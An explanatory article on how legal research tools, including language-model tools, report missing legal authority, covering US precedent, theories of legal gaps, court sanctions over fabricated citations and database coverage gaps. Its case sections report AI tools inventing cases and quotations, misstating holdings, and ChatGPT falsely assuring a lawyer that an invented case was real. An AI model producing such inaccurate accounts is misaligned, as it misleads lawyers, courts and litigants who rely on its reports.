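# Reporting the absence of authority in legal research tools and other high-stakes retrieval systems

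## Legal authority, gaps in the law and the kinds of negative answer

Legal research tools find statutes, regulations and court decisions for lawyers, judges and members of the public. Older tools return a list of documents. Newer ones also use a language model, a program that generates text, to write an answer with citations. Users of both sometimes ask for a case that no court ever decided, or for the answer to a question that the courts have not settled. The correct output is then a report of absence, which states that the tool found no authority, that none exists, or that the question is unsettled. Systems that search medical evidence, patents or the rules on public benefits also need to report absence when the evidence is missing.

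Whether a report of absence is correct depends on how the law ranks its sources. This section describes the ranking in the United States, where most research on these tools has taken place.

### Which authorities a court must follow

An invented federal statute, the Shift Notice Act, requires employers to give "written notice" a week before cutting a worker's hours. A warehouse in Raleigh, North Carolina, sends the notice by text message. The worker sues in the federal district court there, and the outcome depends on whether a text message is written notice.

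The Act is controlling authority, which means a statute, rule or decision that a given court must follow on a given question. Persuasive authority is a source the court may consider but need not follow. The Act does not mention text messages, so the judge in Raleigh will look for decisions interpreting it and will need to know which of them are controlling.

Whether a decision binds a court depends on the rank and territory of the court that issued it. Federal district courts hold trials, courts of appeals review them, and the Supreme Court sits above both. Twelve of the thirteen courts of appeals each cover a region, or circuit, and Raleigh is in the Fourth. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) explains that a court must follow the higher courts whose territory includes it, and may follow other courts' decisions if it finds their reasoning persuasive. A Sixth Circuit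 decision therefore binds federal district courts in Ohio but is only persuasive in Raleigh, and a district court's decision binds no other court. State courts form separate hierarchies. They must follow the US Supreme Court on questions of federal law, but not the Fourth Circuit, so a decision on the Act could bind the federal court in Raleigh but not the state court nearby. A tool needs the jurisdiction, meaning the court system and territory in question, before it can determine whether a controlling decision is missing.

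Only a decision's holding, the part that decides the case, is binding. Suppose the Sixth Circuit rules that a text message is written notice and adds that a voicemail transcript probably would be too. The ruling on text messages is the holding, and the remark about voicemail is dictum, which Georgetown Law (2018) classes as persuasive only. Georgetown Law (2018) also warns that some decisions look binding but are not, such as those of magistrate judges, who handle part of a district court's work but do not bind it.

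Controlling decisions can also lose their force. Courts of appeals usually sit in panels of three judges, and the first published panel decision on a question generally binds later panels in that circuit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), the decision binds them until the Supreme Court or a later panel, usually the en banc court (all or most of its judges), overrules it, or until Congress changes the statute. The overruled decision stays in the databases, and so do the decisions that relied on it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Lexis+ AI, a commercial research tool, which answered a question about abortion law with the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a decision the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited a different case that described *Casey*, and that case was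 real and had never been overturned.

Until a court in the jurisdiction rules on text messages, the Raleigh case raises what is called a question of first impression. "No authority" would be the wrong description, because the Act still controls even though no decision interprets it. The Jacksonville University Library's *Legal Research* guide tells researchers in that position to turn to the law of other jurisdictions as persuasive authority. Griffin (2025) argues in *The Law of First Impression* that whether a question counts as new depends entirely on how abstractly it is described. Two lawyers who know the same cases could therefore disagree about whether the Raleigh question is new. Courts may never have decided whether a text message satisfies the Shift Notice Act, but may have ruled many times on whether an electronic message can satisfy a legal requirement of writing.

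Suppose the Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the West, rejects text messages and so disagrees with the Sixth Circuit. This is a circuit split, a disagreement between federal courts of appeals, each of which binds only the courts in its own circuit. A question is unsettled when no controlling authority answers it or when controlling authorities conflict. In Raleigh, this question is unsettled for the first reason, because neither decision controls in North Carolina.

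Suppose a Fourth Circuit panel sides with the Ninth Circuit on a question that already divides the circuits. The split widens, but the question is now settled in Raleigh because the panel's decision is controlling authority there. A tool that reported to a Raleigh lawyer that "the circuits are divided" would be accurate about the country. If it also described the question as open in Raleigh, it would make a false report of absence, meaning a report of absence made when controlling authority exists. There are many opportunities for this mistake. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 splits that arose or deepened in 2025 and were still in place in July 2026, and its list covers only topics of interest to Congress. A split can last for years because the Supreme Court hears few cases. It decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, while the twelve regional courts of appeals published 3,420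 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year.

### How a retrieval tool produces an answer

Many current research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first searches its corpus, the collection of documents available to it, and a language model then writes an answer from what the search found. When the lawyer in Raleigh types the question about text messages, the system selects the passages that seem most relevant. A well-built legal tool then checks their authority: which court decided each case, whether the decision controls in North Carolina, and whether it is still good law. Finally, the language model receives the question and the passages and writes the answer. Magesh and colleagues treat retrieval and generation as the two essential steps and describe errors that can enter at either. Most retrieval systems rank documents by some kind of textual similarity,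 and a Ninth Circuit opinion about text messages can match the question almost word for word without being controlling in North Carolina. Magesh and colleagues add that if the question is new or the law indeterminate, there may be no set of documents that definitively answers it.

### Six negative answers

When a tool gives no positive answer, its response can mean several different things. The samples below all concern the Shift Notice Act.

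| Negative answer | Sample sentence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No authority exists | "No court has decided whether a text message is written notice under the Act." | A decision by any court on the point |
| None was found | "A search of federal decisions on text messages under the Act returned nothing relevant." | A relevant decision among the results, or a search that never ran |
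| The corpus does not cover it | "This collection does not include district court decisions." | District court decisions in the collection |
| Authorities conflict | "The Sixth Circuit accepts text messages as written notice; the Ninth Circuit does not." | An overruled decision on one side, or two decisions on different questions |
| The question rests on a false premise | "The Supreme Court has not ruled on text messages under the Act, so there is no holding to cite." | A Supreme Court ruling on the point |
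| The tool declines | "I cannot answer that question." | Nothing, since it makes no claim about the law |

"No authority exists" is by far the broadest of these statements, because it covers every court, including those whose decisions the tool cannot search. "None was found" describes one search. It can be literally true even when a controlling decision is in the same corpus but uses "SMS" or "electronic communication" instead of the search term. It is then still a false report of absence, because the lawyer needed that decision and did not get it. The statement about the corpus implies even less about the law, and the vendor can check it against an inventory.

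A report of conflict requires positive evidence in the form of two decisions that are still good law and resolve the same question differently. It must also specify a jurisdiction. Once the Fourth Circuit rules on the question, the sample in the table will still be true, but it will omit the one decision that the judge in Raleigh must follow.

A false premise is a mistaken assumption in the user's question, and some are much easier to refute than others. One query from Magesh and colleagues contained the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalizing same-sex marriage. A tool can correct that by pointing to the decision. Another query was for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels. No document states that such a case does not exist, so the correction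 relies on a failed search and general knowledge of what theft is. It therefore carries the same risk as any other statement that authority does not exist.

All of these can be wrong, but a refusal cannot, or at least not in the same way, because it gives no answer and makes no claim about the state of the law. The sample refusal in Magesh and colleagues begins, "I'm sorry, but I cannot answer that question," and they code such a response as neither correct nor incorrect. (Their "refusal" category also includes irrelevant answers, which are excluded here because they may make claims.) A refusal may still be useless to a lawyer with a deadline. If it includes a reason, it can also be false. "I cannot answer because the courts have not settled this" reports that the law is unsettled, which would be false in Raleigh because of the Fourth Circuit's ruling.

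The same paper defines a hallucination as a response that is false or that falsely claims that a source supports it. By this definition, a tool hallucinates both when it denies that a real case exists and when it produces a fabricated citation (a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist).

### Whether the law has gaps

"The law is unsettled" can mean that no controlling authority states an answer, or that the law contains no answer. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether the second is ever true.

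H. L. A. Hart thought the law is partly "indeterminate or incomplete" and that judges fill the gaps by using a limited discretion to make new law. He accepted that judges reason by analogy from existing law even then. Shiner's *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (2011) collects the relevant passages from Hart's *The Concept of Law*. Different principles can support competing analogies, and the law may not rank them. In the Raleigh case, one principle might be that notice should reach the worker quickly, which favours text messages. Another might be that the worker should have a lasting record, which may not favour them. Hart's position depends on separating what the law is from how a judge should decide a case, since a judge must decide even when the law doesn't settle the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* attributes this distinction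 to Hart and Joseph Raz, among others.

Raz accepted some gaps in the law and denied others. *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure* (Navarro, 2024) summarizes his view that there is a gap when the law is vague or when legal reasons conflict without resolution. The word "written" in the Shift Notice Act may be vague. *Raz on Gaps* discusses a third source, the law's appeals to morality. English contracts can fail because they are immoral. If every such appeal gives judges discretion, it becomes harder to explain how English lawyers know that many contracts are conclusively binding.

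When the law is silent, however, Raz saw no gap. Write LRp for "the law gives a conclusive reason to do p", and L~Rp for "by law, there is no conclusive reason to do p". A gap would be a case in which neither holds, or ~(LRp ∨ L~Rp). Raz also held that by law there is no conclusive reason to do p if and only if the law gives no such reason, or ~LRp ↔ L~Rp. Replacing L~Rp with ~LRp in the first formula gives ~(LRp ∨ ~LRp), a contradiction. In practice, this is the familiar rule that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. If someone claims a service from a neighbour and no law grants a right to it, the claimant loses.

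Navarro objects that this abolishes gaps by definition. Calling an action "permitted" in Raz's sense means only that no law forbids it, and a tautology cannot turn an unregulated case into a regulated one. It also does not follow that judges must dismiss the claim, because a duty to dismiss would need its own legal source. The objection seems right about the logic. Many legal systems may well have a rule requiring dismissal, but then a lawyer should be able to cite its source.

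Ronald Dworkin rejected most of this picture. *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) uses the example of a statute that invalidates "sacrilegious contracts". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and neither the community nor the legislature agrees on whether that makes it sacrilegious. Lawyers nonetheless assume that the contract is either valid or not valid. Dworkin argued that uncertainty about which it is does not show that there is no answer, just as uncertainty about whether Richard III murdered the princes does not show that there is no fact of the matter. On his account, a proposition of law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it over its opposite. The best justification is the one that fits the settled law most closely or, if two fit equally well, the one that is better as political morality. Ties are possible, but Dworkin expected them to be "so rare as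 to be exotic" in a mature legal system.

One weak point in Dworkin's argument is its appeal to political morality, which he concedes cannot break a tie for someone who thinks no moral theory is better than another. Dworkin also relied on how lawyers and judges talk in court, where each side claims that the law already supports it. Hart answered that courtroom language is a poor guide, since eminent judges, when writing more reflectively, have admitted to making law.

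The dispute affects what a tool may correctly report. In the Raleigh example, before the Fourth Circuit ruled, "The law gives no answer" could be true on Hart's view, and on Raz's if the word "written" is vague on this point. Dworkin would think it almost certainly false. "No controlling decision says whether a text message is written notice, and the Sixth and Ninth Circuits disagree" is true on all three views, and anyone can check it against the reported cases. That is a good reason to define an unsettled question by what controlling authorities state. A lawyer persuaded by Dworkin would accept this second report and keep reading, because the existing cases may still favour one side.

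A result is harder to report when no legal source addresses the claim. Suppose the worker also claims a free taxi home on every day with shortened hours, and no statute, contract or decision grants one. On Raz's view, the absence of authority means the claim fails, so it would be a mistake to report the question as "unsettled". On Navarro's view, the law may not regulate the matter at all. If the tool reports only that "no authority exists", the lawyer must still work out whether the client has an open question to argue or no case.

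## Fabricated citations in court filings

Since 2023, courts in dozens of countries have dealt with filings that cite invented cases. Most of their decisions record little beyond the fake citation and the penalty, but a few also record what the lawyer was trying to find. In two of the best-known American examples, the lawyer described first trying an ordinary search and finding nothing.

### Mata v. Avianca

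A metal serving cart struck Roberto Mata's knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. Mata sued the airline, Avianca, in February 2022. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives injured passengers two years to sue, so Avianca asked the federal district court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late. Avianca had gone through bankruptcy in the meantime, and US law automatically halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company. Mata's lawyers therefore wanted legal authority to show that the bankruptcy had tolled, or paused, the two-year period.

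In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) reconstructed the lawyers' research in an opinion on sanctions. Steven Schwartz did the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Schwartz first searched Fastcase, a legal research service, but found nothing because his firm's account had limited access to federal cases. The empty result reflected a gap in the cases he could search and was weak evidence about the law. He then turned to ChatGPT, believing it to be "like a super search engine", but in early 2023 it wrote its answers without searching a collection of cases.

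Schwartz's first prompt began "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant". ChatGPT described the treaty and the bankruptcy rules in general terms and concluded, without citing any cases, that bankruptcy tolls the period. Schwartz then asked for case law in support, for "specific holdings" from federal courts, and for "more cases". In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Schwartz worded each of these follow-up prompts as if favourable decisions existed, and he did not ask in any of them whether a court had ruled the other way.

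The brief of March 1, 2023 cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, purported to be an Eleventh Circuit opinion on exactly the point Schwartz needed, the Montreal Convention's time limit and the effect of a bankruptcy stay. The text first describes a lawsuit over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Its docket number belongs to another case, and the page given in its citation falls inside a decision of a different court. Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

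LoDuca and Schwartz had several chances to catch the fabricated cases. LoDuca read the brief for style and looked up none of the cases. Schwartz searched for *Varghese* and could not find it, although Fastcase confirmed two other cases that ChatGPT had supplied. He testified that he had explained the failure away: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." Avianca's lawyers told the court on March 15 that they could not locate most of the cases, and the court's own search also failed. When Castel ordered copies, LoDuca signed an affidavit attaching excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the leading commercial legal databases.

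Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after repeated warnings. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

Real authority on Schwartz's question existed, and most of it went against Mata. A footnote in Castel's opinion cites Ross (2014), in *Ireland v. AMR Corporation*, a decision from the neighbouring federal district on almost identical facts. A passenger whose American Airlines flight ran off a runway in Jamaica sued nearly three years later and argued that the airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline. Ross dismissed the claim, relying on *Fishman v. Delta Air Lines*, a 1998 Second Circuit decision about an identically worded limit in an earlier treaty. *Fishman* held that the two-year limit is a condition of having a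 claim at all and that state rules for pausing deadlines do not apply to it. *Fishman* also bound Castel, because the Second Circuit covers New York. He dismissed Mata's claim on the same reasoning, according to Lexplug's case summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

Schwartz could also have cited genuine authority in Mata's favour. In *New Pentax Film v. Trans World Airlines* (1996), a judge of the same Manhattan court held that federal bankruptcy law extends the treaty deadline until 30 days after notice that the stay has ended. Ross declined to follow that decision, partly because it predated *Fishman* and partly because the judge had preferred the bankruptcy statute as the newer of two conflicting federal laws. The Montreal Convention is newer than the bankruptcy statute. In 1999, the Eighth Circuit had also assumed, without much discussion, that the 30-day extension applies. Mata sued on February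 2, 2022, after learning in January that Avianca had left bankruptcy, so the extension might have covered him.

"No authority exists" would therefore have been a false report of absence. Whether the question was settled depends on how it is phrased. In *Fishman*, the Second Circuit had more or less answered whether anything can pause the treaty's deadline. But it did not address whether a federal bankruptcy stay extends the deadline, and the judges in New York who had addressed that disagreed with one another. A useful answer would have given Schwartz *Fishman* first, then *Ireland*, then *New Pentax* with the reasons a court might reject it.

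### Park v. Kim

The Second Circuit decided *Park v. Kim* in January 2024, and the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints the relevant part of the opinion in *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*. The appeal arose from a medical malpractice suit, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Lawyer Faces Possible Sanctions for Citing Phony ChatGPT Case* (2024). Jae Lee, the lawyer, wanted support for a point that seemed too obvious to need any. Lee's reply brief cited only two court decisions. The judges could not find one of them, *Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Services*, supposedly a 2014 New York ruling, and ordered Lee to produce a copy.

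Lee replied that no copy was available and explained why. Lee had wanted a case that supported using the minimum wage to calculate compensation for an injured worker with no income records for the previous year. Lee thought this "uncontroversial" and "invested considerable time searching for a case to support this position", without success. By Lee's account in the opinion, Lee "[c]onsequently" turned to ChatGPT, which suggested *Bourguignon*.

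Lee's account deserves some caution, because a lawyer facing discipline has a reason to describe a diligent search and the Second Circuit quoted the account without testing it. Castel did test a similar account from Schwartz, who had sworn that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" other research, then conceded at the hearing that he had done no other research apart from a failed attempt on Fastcase.

The judges in *Park* referred Lee to the court's grievance panel and held that Rule 11, the federal rule under which lawyers vouch for what they file, requires lawyers at least to read the cases they cite. They did not discuss whether New York law supports the minimum-wage point. If a statute or an older decision does, Lee's search missed it, and a tool that reported "nothing found" would have missed it too. If no authority supports the point, Lee could still have openly argued for new law, since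 Rule 11 allows reasonable arguments for it. Lee told the court that the brief used no "specific reasoning or decision" from *Bourguignon*, so the invented case only added a citation to a claim Lee already believed.

### Cases involving specialist legal tools

Schwartz and Lee both used a general chatbot. Lawyers have since made similar errors in filings after using products built for legal work, and the fullest account is the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris*, 171 F.4th 920 (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges, and the district court found that his leadership role called for a tougher sentence. On appeal, his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, an AI product within Westlaw, to create a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious when they saw that the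 file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

Howe's brief cited only real cases, but it included three fake quotations, and the judges could find no relevant authority with similar wording. The brief also misstated two holdings. It cited *United States v. Washington* as a decision reversing this kind of sentencing increase "on similar facts", but the court had upheld the increase. The court in *United States v. Anthony* had overturned one, but over a counting method that was irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant there had conceded being a supervisor. Under the definitions used here, the brief contained three fabricated citations and two real cases cited for claims they do not support.

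Howe needed a Sixth Circuit decision rejecting a leadership increase on facts like Farris's, and the draft appeared to provide two. The court did not say whether any such decision exists, because it left the merits for Farris's next lawyer. It refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline.

The evidence about CoCounsel in *Farris* comes from Howe's admission that AI produced the false quotations and that his briefs misrepresented the two holdings. The opinion does not include his instructions to the program, the draft before his six hours of editing, or any indication of whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw before writing. How to fix the problem depends largely on whether it did. If the program never searched, it could not have detected that supporting authority was missing. If it searched, retrieved *Washington* and then reversed its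 outcome, the fault lies in the writing step.

In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer, Heather Hersh, to pay $2,500 after finding that AI had drafted much or all of a reply brief, that she had not verified it, and that she had not been forthcoming when questioned. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, Hersh named two legal research services, Casetext and vLex, among the sources for the brief. The court did not determine which source had produced the errors.

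Two decisions from May 2026 involve Fastcase, the service where Schwartz had found nothing. Both appear in a public database maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. In *Davis v. Marion County Juvenile Detention Center*, a federal court in Indiana imposed a $2,000 penalty over two invented cases, and the database lists Fastcase as the tool. For *Fuselier v. Riscassi*, from Mississippi, it lists Fastcase and "Google AI", so the invented case could have come from either. Neither entry specifies which Fastcase feature the lawyer used. A plain keyword search returns documents already in the collection, so it is hard to see how one could have invented a case.

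Courts have little reason to investigate the software, because the lawyer's responsibility does not depend on it. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), which concerned a government lawyer's brief, holds that attorneys are responsible for the authorities in their briefs "regardless of how they came to appear". These opinions are good evidence that specialist tools have not kept such errors out of court, but weak evidence of how often the tools fail or at which step.

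### Who files them

Charlotin's database is the usual source for totals. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. As an exception, it also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin calls a judgment call. The material is usually an invented case, but false quotations and misdescribed cases also count. Many entries record a warning or an order to explain rather than a penalty.

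The database listed 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026, up from 1,455 on May 17 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Vaquill reports that it had reached 2,184 by October 10, including 1,492 from the United States. This later total is second-hand but plausible, because it implies about 35 new cases a week since May, nearly the same pace as in the second half of that month. On May 25, 2025, the database had 116 cases, according to a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025). Totals also depend on each tracker's rules for inclusion. A British tracker that includes suspected as well as confirmed cases reached 100 in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

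Two analyses divide the database's American entries by who submitted the filing. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a Stanford study, examined the cases involving lawyers one by one. A year later, Vaquill counted the entries using the database's downloadable file.

| US entries in Charlotin's database | Pfefferkorn, October 2025 | Vaquill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
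| Self-represented litigants | 160 | 885 |
| Lawyers | 114 | 587 |
| Lawyer entries that name a tool | 34 | 117 |
| Of those, entries naming ChatGPT | 18 | about 57 |

The totals grew about fivefold between the two analyses, but the proportions hardly changed, although the analyses sorted the entries slightly differently. In both years, people without a lawyer account for close to 60% of the entries, and ChatGPT accounts for about half of the lawyer entries that name a tool. Roughly 30 to 40 of the 117 entries in the later count name a product sold to lawyers. Four out of five lawyer entries do not name a tool.

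Pfefferkorn left out the self-represented litigants and looked up the law firms behind the 114 lawyer cases. There were 129 firms and government offices, because some cases involved more than one. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Pfefferkorn points to heavy workloads and limited support in small practices. Access to databases may also matter, as it did for Schwartz, whose firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account. The study does not compare the firm-size figures with small firms' share of all court filings, so it can't show that their lawyers make the mistake more often than others.

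### What the count leaves out

The same problem affects the whole database, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Vaquill counts 14 US entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by October. The increase may have come from more lawyers using these tools, or from judges and opponents checking citations more often, so the error rate per filing could have fallen throughout.

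An error also has to be noticed before it can enter the database, and some are noticed late. The entry for *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal decided in May 2026, lists both a lawyer and a judge as having used AI, and records that the appeals court reversed the judgment. An invented case is comparatively easy to catch, since anyone who looks up the citation will find a different case or nothing. (Once courts write about an invented case, traces of it can appear in legal databases, which complicates this check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses the problem.) Looking up the citation won't reveal that a real case's holding has been misdescribed, because someone has to read the case to find that out. The database therefore probably undercounts errors like those in *Farris*, which are also the errors one would expect from a tool that retrieves real documents before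 it writes.

The database doesn't include correct reports of absence. If a tool reports that it found no supporting case and the lawyer drops the argument, no court hears about it. The database is therefore evidence that tools have sometimes handled a missing authority badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often they handle it well.

The database has columns for the court, the party, the tool, the type of error and the outcome, but none for the legal question or for what a competent search would have found. This is its most serious omission for determining what the tools should have said instead. Even the long entry for *Mata*, which mentions the firm's limited research subscription, omits *Fishman* and *Ireland*. A tool may invent a citation when it has missed a real case, when no authority exists on the point, or when controlling authority rules out the argument. To tell these apart,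 a researcher would have to work out the legal question behind each citation and research it as the law stood on the day of filing.

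## Searching: what an empty result does and does not show

Steven Schwartz's search on Fastcase returned nothing, although *Fishman*, a decision that bound the court in *Mata*, had existed for more than 20 years. Jae Lee also searched without success, and nobody has established whether any relevant authority existed. The two results looked the same to the lawyers. To judge how much weight to give an empty result, a lawyer needs to know how the search works, what the corpus leaves out, and how likely it was that a court had ruled on the point.

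### Keyword search and nearest-match search

A keyword system builds an index in advance that lists, for every word, the documents that contain it. If the lawyer in Raleigh searches for "text message" AND "written notice", the system uses those lists to find the documents in which both phrases appear. An empty result has an exact meaning: no document in the corpus contains both phrases. The corpus could still contain an opinion that uses "SMS" throughout.

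Many search boxes don't require a document to match every term exactly. *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (Mart, 2017) explains that when a user enters five terms, the vendor's engineers may have set the program to accept documents containing only four. The program may also add synonyms, and the user can't see which ones. An empty result from a strict service is therefore weaker evidence than one from a loose service, but users often can't tell which kind of service they are using.

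Nearest-match search, also called embedding search, compares meanings instead of words. A model converts each passage in the corpus into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the lawyer types a question, the model converts that too. The system then scores every passage *d* against the question *q*, often with the formula

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

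which gives 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. Finally, the system sorts the passages by score and passes the top few, perhaps ten, to the language model that writes the answer. This method can match "SMS" to "text message" without anyone listing them as synonyms.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is relevant. If no court has ever discussed text messages under the Shift Notice Act, the system will still return the ten passages closest to the question, even if none of them is close.

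Engineers can set a minimum similarity score so that the system returns nothing when no passage reaches it. But a similarity score is not a probability of relevance, and the right cut-off may differ from one question to the next. A high cut-off drops useful passages with unusual wording, and a low one lets in passages that sound relevant but aren't. Magesh and colleagues could not determine what cut-off the commercial tools use or how many passages those tools retrieve. For a nearest-match system, an "empty search" usually means that a person or a later step in the program rejected every result as irrelevant.

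### The opinions of Judge Wilgarten

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, a January 2010 decision from the federal district court in eastern Virginia. The case is real, but Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion. The tool's summary mentioned an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis, which should have cast doubt on Wilgarten's authorship. The opinion was also not notable. It was an unpublished order of about 900 words, and only one later decision outside its own litigation had cited it.

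The researchers think the match probably came from the wording. The order uses "judge" nine times, and the plaintiff's name was William Luther. If so, the search step worked as designed and found the text most similar to "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten". The writing step then used the nearest document as an answer to the question. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and this citation met the vendor's narrow definition because the link led to a real case.

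An exact search for "Wilgarten" in the field that records an opinion's author would have returned nothing. That would have been strong evidence of absence, because a surname has few variants and databases record the author of most opinions. An empty result would be weaker evidence on the Raleigh question, because judges can describe a text message in many ways. A tool that runs both kinds of search could use exact search to test names and citations, and nearest-match search to look for ideas.

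### What the corpus leaves out

A search cannot find a decision that is missing from the database. *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) compared the number of appeals that the federal courts of appeals reported deciding on the merits with the number of decisions in Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law. In one twelve-month period, about 27% of some 34,000 decisions were in none of the three databases. In some years the share was as high as 40%. Lawyers and scholars had widely assumed that coverage was nearly complete, and a Westlaw reference attorney had written in an email that any missing decision would be "a very rare situation".

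One missing decision is *Jones v. Gelb*, which the First Circuit issued in March 2017. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, alleged that an officer had pepper-sprayed him repeatedly while he sat on the ground in full restraints. Relying on decisions from other circuits, the judges ruled that a jury could find the officer had acted maliciously. McAlister argues that the decision made new law in the First Circuit, or at least clarified it. A lawyer there who searched the commercial databases for a similar case would not have found it.

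The databases miss some decisions because they collect mainly from the courts' free websites. A ruling that a panel labels an "opinion" goes on the free site, but one labeled a "judgment" may be available only through PACER, the federal courts' paid system for case files, and the vendors do not routinely pay to retrieve those. The missing decisions appear to come disproportionately from appeals by people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens, so an empty search is probably weaker evidence that no authority exists in those areas than in commercial law.

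A published response, *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals*, notes that McAlister worked from summary statistics and left out the Federal Circuit, the one federal court of appeals without a regional territory. The 27% is therefore an estimate for the twelve regional courts. The missing decisions are unpublished, and unpublished decisions generally do not bind later panels, so the gap weakens the claim that "no court has decided" a question more than the claim that no controlling decision exists.

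Trial courts have a similar gap. McAlister credits Elizabeth McCuskey with the term "submerged precedent" for reasoned district court opinions available only in case files. Some products also cover much less than their users might expect. Mart notes that Google Scholar leaves out unreported cases. Ask Practical Law AI, one of the tools Magesh and colleagues tested, searches guides written by the vendor's editors instead of court decisions.

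Local rules and judges' standing orders can bind the lawyers in a single courtroom, but a collection of opinions will not include them unless the vendor adds them separately. Magesh and colleagues report that by May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had issued standing orders on the use of AI. A lawyer who searched only opinions for restrictions on AI could easily have missed the order that applied.

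Recent decisions are the most worrying gap for anyone looking for controlling authority. A published Fourth Circuit ruling on text messages could control in Raleigh from the day it came out, but a search can't find it until the vendor has loaded and indexed it. A nearest-match system also needs an embedding for it. Until then, the tool would report the question as open even though the court had just decided it.

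### The same search in six databases

Two services that hold the same documents can return very different results for the same search. Mart, who directed the law library at the University of Colorado, tested this with 50 searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext. Each search used the same words in all six databases and covered only published decisions from one federal jurisdiction, so the collections searched were nearly identical. Research assistants read the first ten results from each database for each search, 3,000 in all.

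On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten, and about 7% appeared in all six. The assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant and 57% of Lexis Advance's, compared with 40% to 45% for the other four. The number of matching cases also varied by database, with one search returning 25 cases in one and 1,730 in another.

Results also changed over time. Mart searched four databases for "right to receive information" in 2013 and again in 2016. Seven of the top ten Lexis cases in 2016 had not been in the top ten in 2013, although all seven existed then. The vendor had changed the ranking, and a lawyer who relied on the earlier list would have come away with a different understanding of the law.

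Mart's study shows that the choice of database strongly affects what a lawyer sees first. Someone who reads ten results and concludes that there is no authority might have found it by running the same search in another database. But the study can't show how often a search wrongly comes back empty, because Mart kept only searches that returned at least ten results in every database. When a search fell short, the assistants moved it to another jurisdiction, reworded it or dropped it. A case missing from one database's top ten may also have ranked eleventh there. The figures are for products from about 2016, some of which have since changed owners.

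### How likely authority is after an empty search

The weight of an empty result can be calculated from two numbers. Let *p* be the chance, before searching, that authority on the point exists. Let *r* be the chance that the search would find it if it did exist, taking into account both the search method and any gaps in the corpus. After an empty search, the chance that authority exists is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

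For example, if authority exists for 300 of 1,000 legal questions (p = 0.3), a search with r = 0.8 finds it for 240 and misses it for 60. The other 700 questions have no authority to find, so the lawyer gets 760 empty results, and authority exists in 60 of those cases, or about 8%. With r = 0.4, the search misses 180, so authority exists in 180 of 880 cases, or about 20%.

The starting chance matters even more than the quality of the search:

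| Chance before searching (p) | After an empty search with r = 0.8 | After an empty search with r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 30% | 8% | 20% |
| 90% | 64% | 84% |

The request for a case that treats absorbing sunlight as theft belongs in the top row, where even a poor search justifies a confident answer. Lee's point about the minimum wage may belong in the bottom row. Lee thought it "uncontroversial", and if courts apply a rule routinely, one of them has probably stated it. An empty result for such a rule more likely reflects a bad search than a gap in the law.

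Missing documents limit how high *r* can be. Suppose a lawyer wants any federal appellate decision on a point and, if one exists, it is as likely as any other to be among McAlister's missing 27%. Even a perfect search of the commercial databases then has *r* = 0.73, and with *p* = 0.3 an empty result leaves a 10% chance that the decision exists.

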